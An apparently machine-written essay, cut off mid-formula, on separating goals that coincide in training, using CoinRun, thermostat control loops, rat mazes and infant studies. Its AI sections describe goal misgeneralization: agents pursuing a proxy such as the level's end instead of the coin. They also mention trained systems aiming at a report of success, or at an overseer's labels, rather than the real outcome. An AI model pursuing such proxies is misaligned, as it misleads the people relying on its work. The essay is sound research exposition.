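# When several goals fit the same behaviour: coinciding targets and the tests that separate them

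## How two targets can fit the same behaviour

A target is the variable, state or outcome toward which a system's behaviour tends, such as a steady temperature, a full stomach or a won game. People who study machines, animals and other people usually have to infer the target from the behaviour. This is difficult when two targets coincide, meaning that both lead to the same prediction in every case under consideration. Philosophers call such targets coextensive. The problem arises in control engineering, psychology, economics and machine learning, and the usual remedy is to change the system's situation so that the candidate targets lead to different predictions.

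Household heating is a simple example. A thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on when its sensor reads below that value and off when it reads above. On an ordinary day this keeps both the room and the sensor's reading near 20 °C, so nobody watching the room could tell which of the two the system controls. The two can differ when the sensor misreads the room's temperature. Save on Energy's guide for householders, *The best thermostat placement for energy efficiency*, warns against mounting the device above an air vent or in direct sunlight, because false readings there can make the heating or cooling run unnecessarily.

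The other standard example is CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting a single coin at the far right. An agent (here, a program that chooses the character's moves) that plays well runs right and gets the coin. Its goal may be to get the coin or to reach the end of the level, where the coin has always been. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, and their agent generally ran past it.

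### What makes something a target

Before asking which target a system has, we need some reason to think it has one. *Defining optimization* points out that, whatever happens, someone could claim the system was "optimizing" for exactly that outcome. On that reading, a rock that falls off a cliff into a ditch had the ditch as its target.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* avoids this by considering many courses of events instead of one. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of states (the target configuration set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even when disturbed along the way. A computer program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction fits the definition well. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, it still converges on the same number. A ball in a valley fits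 weakly. It rolls back down if pushed, but it stays stuck behind a barrier, where a robot tasked with getting it to the bottom would lift it over. Billiard balls in motion don't fit at all, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't fit either. It keeps water in the bottle, but a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in.

Disturbances can show that a system has a target without showing which one. Flint's target configuration set is a set of states of the whole physical system, and the same set can have several descriptions. As long as the sensor tracks the room, "the room is at 20 °C" and "the sensor reads 20 °C" describe the same states. If someone opened the windows, swapped the heater for a weaker one and repeated both tests in January, the system would recover each time. That would be good evidence that it has a target, but it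 wouldn't favour either description. Only a disturbance that makes the sensor's reading differ from the room's temperature could separate the two.

A set of states also describes some targets better than others. In Flint's own example, a person working to make money has no resting point, since a higher bank balance is always better. Researchers who train agents therefore tend to state goals as numbers to maximise.

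### Policies, rewards and environments

A reward function assigns a number to each step that an agent takes. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. To score a policy, one adds up its rewards, multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. The average of this sum over all the chance events is the policy's expected return, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. (A utility function does the same job of scoring what happens, and the difference between the two terms does not matter here.)

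*CoinRun* (2023) defines the game's two rival goals as reward functions. R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right end of the level. R is the designers' intended goal. R′ is a proxy goal, which leads to much the same behaviour as R in training but not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal.

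An environment is one setting with its own layout, probabilities and dynamics, such as a single level of the game. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Holding a warm hand to the thermostat's sensor is an intervention on the reading. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines intervention somewhat more broadly, as giving a variable a new set of probabilities, possibly with new causes, while leaving the rules for every other variable unchanged. Under this definition, a distribution shift, which is a change in which situations occur or how often, also counts as an intervention. In the paper's example, an AI weather reporter learns from reports in which temperatures average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and later receives reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20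 °C and the standard deviation is 4 °C.

Many distribution shifts don't separate goals that coincide in training. New background art in every CoinRun level would greatly change what the agent sees, but the coin would still be at the end. A shift matters here only if it makes levels that separate the two goals more common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a shift "proxy-distinguishing" when such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. They are mainly interested in α close to zero and β close to one, where training gives the agent almost no reason to drop the proxy, but pursuing it leads to poor results in almost every deployment level.

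### An exact definition, relative to a set of cases

Friedl and colleagues give the definition of coincidence that the rest of the argument needs. Take an environment, a set S of distributions (each of them one way in which the environment's variables could behave), and two utility functions U and V. Write Opt(U, σ) for the set of all policies that are optimal for U under the distribution σ. The environment is ambiguous between U and V if

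*Opt(U, σ) = Opt(V, σ) for every σ in S.*

The set S is part of the definition. Adding one distribution to it may remove the ambiguity, and shrinking it far enough makes almost any two goals that ever agree count as ambiguous. Asking whether two goals coincide therefore only makes sense for a specified set of cases. Two goals may coincide over all the cases seen so far but not over all the cases that could arise. A distinguishing case is a situation in which the two goals lead to different predictions. A perturbation test produces such a case and checks which prediction holds.

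The definition is demanding in one respect, because the whole sets of optimal policies have to match. An observer who watches one agent sees only one policy, which may be optimal for many utility functions whose optimal sets differ. A utility function that gives every outcome the same score makes all policies optimal, so any behaviour fits it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a one-sided condition, under which a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a coin. The intended goal is to get the coin, and the proxy is to get it by the upper route. The upper route earns full reward, so training in this level never penalises an agent that pursues the proxy well and cannot correct it. The level can still provide information about an agent's goal, because an agent that takes the lower route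 shows that it does not have the proxy.

### Three goals in a level ten columns wide

A small game illustrates the definition. Its levels are ten columns wide, and a level ends when the character picks up the coin or reaches column 10. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one. "Reach the coin" gives a reward of 1 for picking up the coin, and "reach the end" gives 1 for arriving in column 10. "Keep moving right" gives 1 for each step to the right and −10 for each step to the left.

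In level A, the character starts in column 1 and the coin is in column 10. The best plan for all three goals is to walk right nine times.

In level B the coin sits on a ledge above column 4. An agent that pursues the coin climbs up to it, while an agent with either of the other goals walks underneath and on to column 10. If the coin lay on the floor, an agent with any of the three goals would pick it up in passing, and the level would not show which goal the agent had.

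A level with a dead end can separate the other two targets, reaching the end of the level and moving right. In level C, the character starts in column 5 and the coin is back in column 10, but a solid block at column 8 ends the floor. To reach column 10, the character must climb a ladder in column 2 and follow an upper path. An agent that pursues the coin or the end walks three steps left and climbs the ladder. Under "keep moving right", those three steps lower the score by about 30, and the eight steps along the upper path add back at most 8, so the best plan is to walk to the block and stay there.

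| Level | Reach the coin | Reach the end | Keep moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin in column 10 | walks right to 10 | walks right to 10 | walks right to 10 |
| B: coin on a ledge above column 4 | climbs to the coin | walks right to 10 | walks right to 10 |
| C: dead end at column 8, ladder in column 2 | goes back to the ladder, then to 10 | goes back to the ladder, then to 10 | walks right to 8 and stays |

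If S contains only level A, all three goals coincide, and more runs of level A would not separate them. Adding level B still leaves "reach the end" and "keep moving right" ambiguous, while adding level C instead leaves "reach the coin" and "reach the end" ambiguous. Telling all three apart requires both B and C.

Even then, the levels separate only the goals that somebody thought to list. For example, "touch the wall behind column 10" coincides with "reach the end" in all three levels, and separating them would take a level with the wall somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues had a similar problem with their real agent, which might have been heading for the end wall or just heading right, so they built levels with a wall the character could walk through.

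The definition also covers only optimal policies, but mistakes can help distinguish goals when successes don't. A character that falls into a pit in column 6 of level A has earned nothing toward the coin or the end, but nearly 5 for moving right. An agent whose goal is to move right might therefore take different risks near the pit than one whose goal is to reach the coin or the end. To infer their goals from those risks, an observer would need to know how good each agent is at jumping.

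### Why targets coincide, and what could separate them

The right remedy depends on why the targets coincide in the first place.

Sometimes the observer hasn't seen enough behaviour to separate two targets. Suppose the game puts the coin away from the end in 2% of levels. Someone who watches 50 levels has a 36% chance of seeing none of these, and then couldn't tell whether the target was the coin or the end. After 200 levels the chance is below 2%. In this case, more data from the same source is enough to solve the problem, though it may take a while to collect.

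More training data does not help when two targets coincide because of how the training was designed. CoinRun can generate as many levels as anyone wants from numerical seeds, but in the original game every level has the coin at the far right. Separating the targets requires changing the environment, though the change can be small. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere.

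New environments can also fail to separate two targets if a causal chain connects them. The room's temperature causes the sensor's reading. A colder winter, a bigger house or a different heater will change both together, because in every house the temperature affects the thermostat through the sensor. Intervening on the link separates them, for example by warming the sensor but not the room. By contrast, neither the coin's position nor the position of the level's end causes the other, so a level designer can move either one independently.

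Friedl and colleagues describe a causal chain with a person in the middle. A program learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, "give the correct label" and "give the label that the engineer would give" are both optimal. The two targets call for different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Hard enough code can therefore separate them without an experimenter intervening, but the test needs someone who knows the correct labels, which the engineer by assumption does not.

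One target may also be a means to the other. In a game that Langosco and colleagues call Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. When there are twice as many chests as keys, every key is worth fetching, both for an agent that pursues chests and for one that pursues keys. The match is imperfect, because an agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would earn nothing, but it is close enough for one goal to pass for the other. Here the remedy is to remove the need for the means. With twice as many keys as chests, half of the keys open nothing, and an agent that makes detours to collect them all is doing something that the chests cannot explain. (Bad planning might explain it, which is a problem for perturbation tests in general.)

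That leaves coincidences that no test can break. Quine's (1951) classic example in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* is a pair that a test could separate, although it may seem to belong here. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension (the class of all the things a term is true of). But they differ in meaning, and their agreement rests on accidental facts about animals. A predator that hunts creatures with hearts will also hunt creatures with kidneys in any forest where a biologist is likely to watch it. Still, a creature can have a heart and no kidneys, as is true of dialysis patients who have lost both.

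The pair in *Coextension and identity* is "triangular" and "trilateral". A machine that keeps tiles with three angles and a machine that keeps tiles with three sides keep the same tiles in every possible environment, because no tile has one feature without the other. Philosophers usually explain this kind of necessary agreement in terms of possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), two claims are necessarily equivalent if they are true in the same ways that things could have been. A perturbation test cannot separate the two targets, since there is no situation in which they would favour different tiles. One could open the machine and find that it counts corners, but that would be a fact about its mechanism and would not change which tiles count as a success. Similarly, doubling every reward in a reward function leaves every comparison between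 policies unchanged, so no choice the agent makes could show which of the two functions it has.

Two properties can also coincide because of a law of nature. That link is stronger than the one between having a heart and having kidneys, but weaker than the logical link between a triangle's having equal sides and its having equal angles. As far as physicists can measure, an object's resistance to being pushed is proportional to the pull of gravity on it, so a machine that sorted stones by one would also sort them by the other. A world in which the two weren't proportional is logically possible, but no experimenter can create one to test which property the machine uses.

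Quine would have objected to drawing this line too confidently, because he concluded that nobody had managed to separate truths that rest on meaning from truths that rest on fact, even for "bachelor" and "unmarried man". For testing, it is usually enough to ask whether anyone can produce a case that distinguishes the two targets. The answer changes with technique. For example, a century ago no doctor could have kept a patient without kidneys alive for long, but doctors now can.

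## Which variable does a thermostat control?

William Powers began applying the engineering of feedback devices to animals and people in the 1950s. He worked out a general procedure for deciding between candidate variables, such as the room's temperature and the thermostat's reading.

The procedure comes from Powers's perceptual control theory, which holds that an organism varies its actions to keep what it senses close to an internal standard, which he called the reference signal. A thermostat's standard is its set point, which the user chooses with a dial. An animal's standard is inside the animal, so an observer has to infer it. A system that works this way is a control system, but not everything that resists disturbances is a control system. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) points out that a nail can also keep something in place against the forces on it, but a control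 system draws on a source of energy to do so.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set out the procedure, the Test for the Controlled Variable, in nine steps. They come down to these:

1. Guess a variable that the system might control.
2. Disturb that variable, in different directions and by different amounts.
3. Work out how far each disturbance would move it if no control system were acting.
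4. Measure how far it actually moves. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess and try another.
5. If it moves much less, find out what is opposing the disturbance, and check that this is the system's own action.
6. Find the means by which the system senses the variable, and block it. If the resistance continues, that was the wrong sensor.

Powers gives the example of a life-sized statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. If an iron rod is holding it up from behind, there is no control system, and the prediction that it would tilt left out the rod. But suppose that motors tilt the base just enough to oppose every push, and that their wires lead to a black box a few yards away. The box senses where the statue's weight bears down, through four strain gauges in the base. A passer-by would naturally guess that it controls the statue's angle, which is related to where the weight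 bears down but is not what the box senses, and that a nearby photocell is the sensor. Covering the photocell turns on the floodlights, and the statue still resists pushes. Once the experimenter disconnects the strain gauges, a push does tilt the statue.

### Four cursors and one handle

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, tried the test on people. The subject watched four cursors move up and down a screen, each under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the subject to pick one cursor and hold it steady. Because the handle moved every cursor, an observer could not tell from the direction of a movement which one the subject had picked.

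For each cursor, Powers calculated how much its position would vary if the handle movements and the disturbances added up at random, and compared this with how much it actually varied. His "stability factor" is zero when the two match and negative when the subject's behaviour steadies the cursor. It was typically between −4 and −9 for a cursor under control. For the other cursors, it ranged from −1 to +1 on short runs and was close to zero on ten-minute runs. He then covered the cursors with a strip of cardboard. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when it was covered, but covering the others had no effect.

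A simpler method, looking for whatever best predicts the subject's hand movements, would have given the wrong answer. The handle's correlation with the controlled cursor was normally below 0.1, while its correlation with the disturbance, which the subject couldn't see, was normally above 0.99. Good control removes most of the variation in the controlled variable, so little is left to correlate with anything else.

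Powers thought that results like these undermined the basis of experimental psychology. That is a broad claim to base on a few demonstrations, which he had selected from dozens for their reliability and run with practised subjects who were following his instructions. The demonstrations do show that the test can recover an answer the subject already knows. Later results from a different task are consistent with his. In *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states but a high entropy of actions* (2021), people balanced inverted pendulums of different lengths, and success was associated with less variety in the pendulum's states and more in people's actions.

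In a further experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of one cursor. Many were baffled at first, but most eventually found a way, such as keeping two cursors level with each other or three in a straight line. He counted at least 16 quantities that a subject could control with that one handle, though only one at a time. An experimenter who tested only the positions of the four cursors would have seen them all wander and might have concluded that the subject was controlling nothing. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for building self-organising machines, points out that even a successful test does not reveal what else the system could control or how to make it switch.

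### Guesses that nearly coincide

Good guesses can also be hard to tell apart. Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how a baseball outfielder gets to a fly ball, and Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) set out to decide between them in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*. The fielder might predict the landing point from a mental model of the ball's flight. The fielder might instead cancel the ball's optical acceleration, moving back when its rising image speeds up and forward when it slows down. Or the fielder might run so that the image follows a straight line.

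Warren said in Science 2.0's *How Do Outfielders Catch Fly Balls* that the theories "all predict the same thing" for ordinary balls. The team therefore had a dozen experienced players chase virtual balls, which could change motion in mid-flight in ways no real ball would. The players ran as the acceleration account predicted.

The psychologist Richard Marken proposes a fourth candidate, the image's velocity. In *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, an online simulation of the two accounts, the acceleration model misses many balls that the velocity model catches easily. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model that catches more balls does not necessarily work as people do. The two variables are also closely related, because a fielder who keeps the image's velocity constant also keeps its acceleration at zero. To separate them, a disturbance would have to leave the image moving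 steadily at a new velocity. A fielder who controlled velocity would then run to restore the old one, while a fielder who controlled acceleration would have nothing left to correct.

### The thermostat worked through

A thermostat allows the whole calculation. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the heater doesn't just switch on and off but gives more heat the further the reading falls below the set point. Then

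*T = T_out + K(r − s)* and *s = T + b*,

where T is the room's temperature, T_out the temperature outside, r the set point, s the sensor's reading and b the sensor's bias, or how many degrees too high it reads. K is the strength of the response. With K = 19, each degree of shortfall in the reading brings enough heat to raise the room by 19 degrees above the temperature outside. Combining the two equations gives

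*T = (T_out + K(r − b)) / (1 + K)*.

With the set point at 20, this gives:

| Outside | Sensor bias | Room | Reading | Warming by the heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 16.65 | 19.65 | 6.65 |

When the temperature outside falls from 10 to 0 degrees, the room cools by only half a degree, because the heater doubles its output. If the output had stayed fixed, the room would have cooled by 10 degrees. The room's temperature therefore looks like a controlled variable, but so does the thermostat's reading, which also drops by half a degree instead of 10.

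Now suppose sunlight makes the sensor read 3 degrees too high. If the heater's output were fixed, the reading would rise by 3 degrees and the room's temperature would not change. Instead, the reading rises by 0.15 degrees and the room cools by 2.85, because the heater cuts its output in response to the higher reading. This moves the room away from 20 degrees, so the thermostat controls the reading and not the room's temperature.

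More precise control doesn't help. As K grows, the reading approaches 20 and the room approaches 17, so with a perfect controller the room would differ from 20 by the sensor's full error.

This fits Powers's theory, which he summarized by saying that control systems control what they sense. He thought the same was true of people. If a slowly swinging prism stood between the screen and the subject's eyes, the subject would keep the pattern regular as seen through the prism, and the cursor on the screen would move irregularly. "The subject controls the visual image, not the reality," Powers wrote. Similarly, trained systems may aim at a report of success instead of success itself.

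In his view, the householder's target is the room's temperature, and the thermostat serves that target only as long as its reading follows that temperature. The designer therefore has to make the device's input depend strictly on the effect the user wants and on nothing else. Advice to keep thermostats out of direct sunlight has the same purpose.

### Following the signal inward

The sensor's reading is a voltage, which a wire carries to the comparator, the part that subtracts it from the set point. Suppose interference on the wire adds the equivalent of 2 degrees. The room settles at 17.6 degrees, the sensor's voltage corresponds to 17.6, and the comparator's input corresponds to 19.6. By the reasoning that favoured the reading over the room, the thermostat controls the comparator's input rather than the sensor's voltage.

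If the comparator itself is faulty and adds 2 to every difference it computes, the room temperature and the comparator's input both settle at 21.4. Only the comparator's output stays near its old value, at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

The retreat stops at the amplifier, which turns small differences into large changes in heat. The heater's output varies widely so that the signals before the amplifier can stay nearly constant. A feedback loop's equations alone don't mark this boundary. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of systems theory, notes that one could turn the diagram upside down and treat the action as the perception. The loop is asymmetric because the controller amplifies far more than its environment does.

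In a device with a single chain of parts, the test does move the identified target further inward as long as someone can disturb the next link. But the resulting description, that the device keeps the difference between its input and its set point small, is a poor one for most purposes. It also fits refrigerators and cruise controls, and it doesn't tell anyone whether the device will keep a room warm, because it leaves out the link between the signal and the room.

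Other devices have no innermost signal for the test to find. Suppose three small heat pumps, which can cool as well as heat, share a room, each with its own sensor and a third of the original strength. If one sensor reads 3 degrees too high, its pump cools the room while the other two heat it, and the room settles at 18.55 degrees. The three readings are then 18.55, 18.55 and 21.55. Their average is 19.55, almost the same as before the fault, although it would have risen by a full degree if the pumps hadn't responded. So the average, which no wire carries, passes the test better than the room's temperature or any single reading.

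*Selection vs Control*, an essay on different kinds of optimisation, argues that a thermostat-like system with many sensors and actuators may not represent its target in any one place. Powers similarly noted that the quantities people control are often functions of many signals, and he warned that one might not find them even on the retina.

### Several sensors in one room

Someone who wants to say that a thermostat controls the room's temperature can reply to Powers by building a better thermostat, one that has three sensors and acts on the median reading. If one sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the median is still correct and the room stays at 19.5. The same holds for any other fault in a single sensor, however large. With five sensors, it holds for faults in any two.

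Powers could correctly answer that this device controls the median, and two simultaneous faults would show it. If sunlight makes two of the three sensors read 3 degrees too high, the room falls to 16.65 degrees while the median stays at 19.65. But when at most one sensor is faulty, the room's temperature and the median coincide, so no test limited to those cases could show that the device controls the median rather than the room's temperature. In the original thermostat, however, any sensor fault separates the room's temperature from the reading.

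Control of a distal target, meaning something out in the world such as the room's temperature, therefore comes in degrees. One measure is the range of faults and disturbances through which the target stays where it was. By this measure, the three-sensor device controls the room's temperature better than the one-sensor device, and three sensors on different walls do better than three in the same patch of sunlight.

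A system can also correct a sensor without having a spare. Powers mentions a helmsman who remembers that magnetic north lies to the west of true north, and who therefore keeps the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course. A test using only the compass would show that the helmsman keeps its reading steady, but if the remembered deviation changed, the helmsman would change the reading to hold the course. On Powers's theory, a higher-level control system does this by adjusting the reference signal of a lower one. The higher system still controls a perception, but one that combines the compass reading with what the helmsman knows about the compass. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly imagined giving a thermostat more ways of sensing and heating its room.

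### Where a goal can be redirected

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* also discusses what Flint calls retargetability, or how easily an optimizing system can be given a new target. Changing a few memory registers in a robot could make it carry a vase to a different place, but no comparably small change would make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else.

A reader of the essay commented that it seems to matter where in the system a change is made. Turning up a thermostat's dial makes the room warmer, and so does tampering with the sensor so that it reports lower temperatures. Fitting a more powerful heating element does not change the final temperature. The reader suggested that a goal may be located at the last place in the causal chain where a change alters the system's target states.

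The equations for the one-sensor thermostat largely bear out the observation. With the temperature outside at 10, the results are:

| Change | Room | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Dial turned up by 3 | 22.35 | 22.35 |
| Sensor reads 3 too low | 22.35 | 19.35 |
| Heater responds twice as strongly (K = 38) | 19.74 | 19.74 |
| Heater always adds 3 degrees of warming | 19.65 | 19.65 |

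A 3-degree change before the comparator shifts the room's temperature by almost 3 degrees, while the same change at the heater has almost no effect because the rest of the loop corrects for it. Some changes to the heater do have a large effect. If it can warm the room by at most 15 degrees and the temperature outside is 0, the room stays at 15, whereas a stronger heater would bring it up to 19. Reversing the heater, so that it cools the room whenever the reading is low, would keep driving the temperature away from the set point. But these changes restore or destroy the thermostat's control without giving it a new target, so they don't count against the suggestion.

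The harder problem is that the suggestion takes the target for granted. We have to know which variable the thermostat controls before we can say whether its goal can be changed at the sensor. Tampering with the sensor changes the room's temperature by 2.85 degrees but the reading by only 0.15. This redirects the system if the target is the room's temperature, but if the target is the reading, the tampering is a disturbance that the system has resisted. Turning the dial avoids this difficulty because it changes the temperature and the reading together, but for the same reason it cannot show which of them is the target.

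## Experiments that separate matching goals in animals and infants

Nobody can write down equations for a rat's behaviour as they can for a thermostat's, so psychologists have trained animals in situations where two goals coincide and then run perturbation tests. A version of this method also works with infants too young to answer questions.

### Place or turn

Suppose a rat always starts in the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and always finds food in the west arm. It learns to run to the middle and turn right. It may be heading for the place where the food is, or it may only have learned to turn right. In the 1940s, the choice between these explanations was part of a larger dispute between Edward Tolman and Clark Hull. Tolman held that animals learn the layout of their surroundings and use it to get what they want, while Hull held that repetition teaches them to make particular responses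 to particular stimuli.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) compared two tasks in *Studies in spatial learning. II. Place learning versus response learning*. In both, the rats started sometimes in the north arm and sometimes in the south. In one task, the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the other task, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, according to Goodman's (2021) history of these experiments, *Place vs. Response Learning*. This result shows which rule rats learn more easily, but not what a rat has learned when both rules work.

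Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan tested that question directly. Their rats always started from the same place and found food in the same arm. The surroundings were plain, and the only landmark was a ten-inch reflective disc outside the maze. The experimenters then moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Rats that used it to find the food should have gone to the opposite arm, but most made the same turn as before. Goodman points out that running toward a disc could be a learned response to a stimulus, so even a rat that followed the disc would not have been clear evidence for Tolman. Later experimenters used several landmarks, kept them in place, and started the rat from the opposite arm. When the rat starts from the south, the familiar right turn leads east, away from the food, and it has to turn left to reach the old place.

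Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, used this test twice on the same rats, on days 8 and 16 of the experiment. Shortly before each test they injected either saline, which has no effect, or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that silences the surrounding brain tissue for a while. The injections went into one of two regions, the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Most rats in each group behaved as follows:

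| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | went to the place | made the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | made the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | went to the place | went to the place |

The saline rats shifted from place to turn with longer training. By day 16 the rats had learned both, and the turn had come to control what they did. Rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place that day, so they must still have known where the food was. On day 8 the turn was apparently still too weak to guide behaviour, since silencing the hippocampus left rats with no preference. Starting a rat from the opposite arm therefore shows only which disposition is in control at that moment, and the rat may have another that would take over if the first one failed.

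The shift also depends on conditions. Goodman reports that a room full of landmarks favours place learning, while stress favours turn learning. Rats learn places faster and turns more slowly when trials are 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart. In water mazes, some rats use the turn first and the place later, the reverse of the usual order. Some researchers have found the usual shift only in males. The psychologist Frank Restle, reviewing the early experiments, concluded that it was fruitless to ask whether rats were by nature place learners or turn learners.

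Another possibility is that the rat learned to head west, which leads to the same place even when it starts from the opposite arm. To test whether the rat learned the direction or the place, an experimenter could move the whole maze west by two arm lengths, so that the end of the east arm lies where the food used to be.

| Situation | Go to the old place | Head west | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
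| Training, start in the north | west arm | west arm | west arm |
| Start in the south | west arm | west arm | east arm |
| Maze moved, start in the north | east arm | west arm | west arm |

As with the game levels in the first section, it takes both tests to tell the three apart.

Going to the right place also doesn't require a detailed map of the room, since a rat could just run toward whichever landmark is nearest to the food. Tolman's group also reported that rats would take a shortcut to food in a maze with paths fanning out like the rays of the sun. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves pooled the attempts to repeat that experiment and found that it replicates poorly, which weakens the evidence for detailed maps. This makes it riskier to infer that a rat used a map because it went to the right place, though it doesn't affect the findings about which arm rats choose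 in the cross-shaped maze.

### Object or location

When someone reaches repeatedly for a toy bear on the left, the goal could be the bear or the spot on the left. Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, tested whether infants see the object or the location as the goal. The infants watched an actor grasp one of two toys until they lost interest (habituation). Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In some test events the actor reached to the old location and grasped the other toy, and in others she reached to the new location for the same toy. Infants generally look longer at events they don't expect, so an infant who had taken the toy as the goal should look longer when the actor grasped the other toy.

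In Woodward's experiments, infants repeatedly watched an actor reach for one of two toys, and then the toys swapped places. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in its new place. They showed no such pattern when a rod of about the same size and shape as the actor's arm touched the toys instead. This control matters because a new pairing of toy and location might attract an infant's attention whatever touched the toy. Woodward found a similar but weaker pattern in five-month-olds. Six-month-olds showed it for a human hand, but not for an inanimate object with finger-like parts that closed around the toy.

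Here the infants attribute a goal to someone else. The experiment shows how they choose between two goals that have coincided so far. It cannot show that they were right about the actor, because she was following a script.

The effect has been replicated in many laboratories, and Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) list versions in which the actor picks the toy up or moves toward it with her whole body. It is less certain what the infants understand, because the swap only distinguishes reaching for a toy from reaching for a location. With two toys on the stage, "get the bear" and "avoid the ball" lead to the same reaches before and after the swap. Feiman and colleagues tested approach and avoidance separately and found that infants recognised only approach.

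Someone who reaches for a toy bear could want that particular bear or any bear. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, ran six experiments with trucks and dolls to test how broadly 12-month-olds define the goal of a reach. The infants took the reaches as directed at a kind of object, at least as broad as "truck" or "doll", rather than at one particular object. An adult who saw a child reach for her own doll every night would probably infer that she wanted that specific doll.

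The second toy also matters, since infants who have only seen a hand reach for a toy on its own usually don't look longer when it later reaches for a different one. In one experiment in *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* (2020), infants who had seen only one object during familiarisation later looked for about 15 seconds at a reach for it and about 7 seconds at a reach for another object. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, though the familiar object was hidden at the time, which may have made a difference. One explanation is that infants need to see a choice before they attribute a preference. Hernik and Southgate challenged this in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012) by showing infants an agent that detoured around a wall to reach a single object. When a second object appeared, nine-month-olds still expected the agent to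 go for the first. To test whether the detour's efficiency mattered, the experimenters showed a control group the same curved path without the wall.

A more serious challenge is that the result may depend on the measure. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) compared how long infants looked after a reach with where they looked during it. At nine months, looking time depended on which toy the hand reached for, but the infants' anticipatory glances did not follow the toy and, if anything, went to the old location. The two measures agreed only after the third birthday. However, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016), a review, cites evidence that infants' glances do predict which toy the hand will reach for. Perhaps infants, like Packard and McGaugh's rats, register both the object and the location, and the measure determines which one researchers detect.

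Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things themselves, look equally long at both of Woodward's test events. They may see no goal in the reach, or they may be undecided between the object and the place. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, suspected the second explanation, so they separated the two goals before the test. Some infants saw an actor reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw her reach to the same place whatever was there. Each group then expected her to keep pursuing the same goal. An observer who favours neither goal may therefore be responding reasonably to evidence that fits both.

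### Outcome or habit

The maze and toy experiments test which of two things behaviour is directed at. But a rat that presses a lever for food may not be pursuing anything when it does so. If pressing has produced food often enough, the sight of the lever alone may trigger the press.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever to get a particular food. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and also received another food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the experimenters returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Illness in general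 can't explain this difference, because both groups had been ill. Nor could the rats have learned during the test that pressing produced a food they now disliked, because it produced nothing. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food was bad.

A rat that presses as much as before is acting out of habit, meaning that its pressing doesn't depend on the food's current value. It then makes little sense to ask whether the rat is pressing for the taste or the calories. The question does make sense if the rat presses less, but this test doesn't answer it, because the aversion lowers the value of the food as a whole.

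A design with two levers gets closer to showing which outcome an action is for. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, a neuroscience study that uses it, one lever had produced food pellets and the other sugar solution. The experimenters let the rats eat or drink their fill of one of these for an hour, then offered both levers for ten minutes without delivering anything. They scored the result as

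*(V − D) / (V + D)*,

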